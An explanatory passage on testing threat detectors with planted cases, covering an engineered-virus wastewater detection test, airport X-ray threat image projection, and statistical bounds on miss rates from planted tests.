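Testers can plant a known case and check whether the system misses it. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), now called SecureBio Detection, ran such a test on its method for finding engineered viruses. At the end of September 2024, its partners at the University of Missouri divided a sample of city wastewater into four parts. They added a different engineered viral particle to each of three parts and left the fourth as a control. All three particles came from the same laboratory strain of HIV, with different pieces of genetic material inserted.

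The system looks for junctions between viral and inserted sequences.

| Sample | Read pairs in total | From the added particle | Containing a junction | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v549 | 780 million | 291,528 | 7,540 | 6,714 (89%) |
| Puro | 786 million | 8,383 | 149 | 118 (79%) |
| v530 | 668 million | 329 | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Control | 840 million | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The system flagged all three particles. It flagged nothing in the control, which had three matching read pairs, probably from contamination between samples. On average, it flagged 85% of the read pairs that contained a junction, compared with 71% in the group's simulations. The NAO had not yet worked out why the real result was better.

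This is good evidence that the laboratory work and the software function together on real sewage, but weaker evidence of how little virus the system can detect. The v530 sample had only eight junction pairs among 668 million. At a tenth of that concentration there would have been about one, and the system normally has to detect a junction more than once before it raises a flag. The test also started with particles added in a laboratory and ended when the system raised a flag, so it did not measure how much of the virus infected people would shed or whether a reviewer would recognise it.

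### Planting weapons in airport baggage

Airports use planted cases on a far larger scale to test human screeners. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect something and learn at once whether the threat was planted. The method is also meant to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets.

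*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored higher on planted images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of finding the real item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the planted-image score.

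But the planted images were easier to detect than the items in covert tests, of which screeners found 79%. Buser and colleagues warn that a 90% score on planted images does not mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats. In an earlier study they cite, screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, also caution that artificial-looking images could undermine the method.

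Scores on the planted images rose over the four years, but the data cannot show whether the screeners became more skilled or learned to recognize the images. Each of the two image libraries had about 1,000 images, including four angles of every item, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The test also became worse at telling good screeners from poor ones as scores approached their maximum. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. Reaching that level took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

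A security operations centre could mix planted alerts into its queue in the same way. At the airport, 2.9% of bags contained a planted image. At that rate, an analyst who reviews 80 alerts a day would see two or three planted ones, so collecting 100 results would take about 43 working days. Analysts should not be able to tell which alerts are planted until they have given their verdict. Buser and colleagues also describe screeners who assume a bag is safe once the system tells them no image was planted, and the centre should watch for the same habit in its analysts.

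### What planted cases add to other tests

Withholding a known class from the training data, as Zaro did with attack families, takes less work than planting cases and works at a much larger scale.

| | Withholding a known class | Planting cases | Auditing random unflagged events |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | The detector | The detector and, if they don't know about it, the reviewers | The detector, on live events |
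| Number of threats tested | Often thousands | Usually tens or hundreds | Very few, when threats are rare |
| Main weakness | The developers already know the class | Somebody has to imagine the threat | The reviewer may not recognise a new threat |

Developers who withhold a class from training have usually chosen the detector's features with knowledge of that class, and the withheld examples may come from the same recordings as the rest of the data. Image benchmarks have a similar problem when they use a second collection of photographs to represent the unknown. Planted cases can avoid this if their designers work separately from the developers, but the way they are made may distinguish them from real cases.

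*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud by AI agents that spend money, checked for this by training a classifier on features that should be irrelevant, such as session length. The classifier could not identify any of the planted attacks. A surveillance team could do the same with file sizes or timestamps. If a simple classifier can pick out the planted cases from those alone, the detector might do so too, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it catches real threats.

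### What 60 tests without a miss can show

Suppose the system misses a share *m* of threats like the planted ones. If the tests are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a miss is

(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* for which this chance is 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the system catches all 60 test threats, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 4.9%. With any higher miss rate, it would catch all 60 less than 5% of the time.

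| Planted tests, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the system misses one of the 60, the bound rises to 7.7%. The first row applies to the sewage experiment, which produced thousands of flagged read pairs but tested only three particles. On its own, the experiment cannot rule out that the system misses more than half of engineered viruses. Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because the particles were so similar that they were hardly independent tests.

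Splitting the tests among several kinds of threat also weakens the result for each kind. If the 60 tests consist of 12 from each of five kinds, the upper bound is still 4.9% for that mixture, but 22% for any one kind. Keeping every bound below 5% would take 300 tests.

The bound applies only to threats like those in the tests. Suppose 80% of future threats resemble the planted ones, and the system misses 1% of these. The other 20% are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the system misses 90% of them. The overall miss rate would be 19%, but the system would still have a 55% chance of passing all 60 tests. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the higher rate, and nobody knows the real proportions.

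Testers can make their cases less predictable by recruiting people who don't know how the detector works to write the cases, and by replacing them often so that neither the model nor the reviewers learn them. They can also keep a copy of an old detector and test it on threats discovered after it was built. This test will still leave out the most elusive threats, because it can only include threats that somebody has discovered.

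### What an outsider should ask to see

An outsider, such as a school board or a health department, cannot judge a system by its accuracy or its number of alerts. The following measures would be more useful, although each can be misleading on its own.

| Measure | What the operator should publish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in planted tests | Misses and total tests, who designed them, and whether reviewers knew | The cases may be easy or familiar |
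| Audit findings | How many unflagged events reviewers examined, how they chose them, and what they found | A small audit will probably find nothing |
| False alarms per reviewer-hour | False alarms and benign positives, counted separately | The number falls if the detector stops flagging a kind of threat |
| Time to verdict | The median, the slowest 10%, and the number of alerts nobody reviewed | It looks short if unread alerts are left out |
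| Time from verdict to update | Separate times for rules that add alerts and rules that suppress them | A fast update may have skipped its checks |
| Results by type of novelty | Misses and totals for each type, near and far from the training data | Small groups differ by chance |

The last row needs particular care. *Agentic Commerce Bench* has about 30 attacks of each type, so each detection rate has a margin of error of ±19 percentage points. The paper advises against drawing conclusions from smaller differences. An operator with only 12 tests of each type should publish the counts but not a ranking.

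The audit results also need dates, because the risk can change after an audit. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* proves that past labels cannot guarantee anything about today's risk without an assumption about how fast the risk can change. Without that assumption, the same past records are consistent with every automated decision today being wrong. The paper proposes that the operator choose a maximum rate of change in advance and add an allowance for the age of the evidence. If the miss rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a week and the audits are eight weeks old on average, the operator adds 0.8 points to the upper bound on the miss rate.

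Collecting fresh evidence takes up reviewers' time. The paper tested its method on three sets of financial data, using simulated audits and assuming that the risk did not change. The method automated 67 to 84% of decisions, while audits and the remaining reviews covered 24 to 46% of all events. Too few audits delayed permission to automate anything, while too many used up the time that automation was supposed to save.
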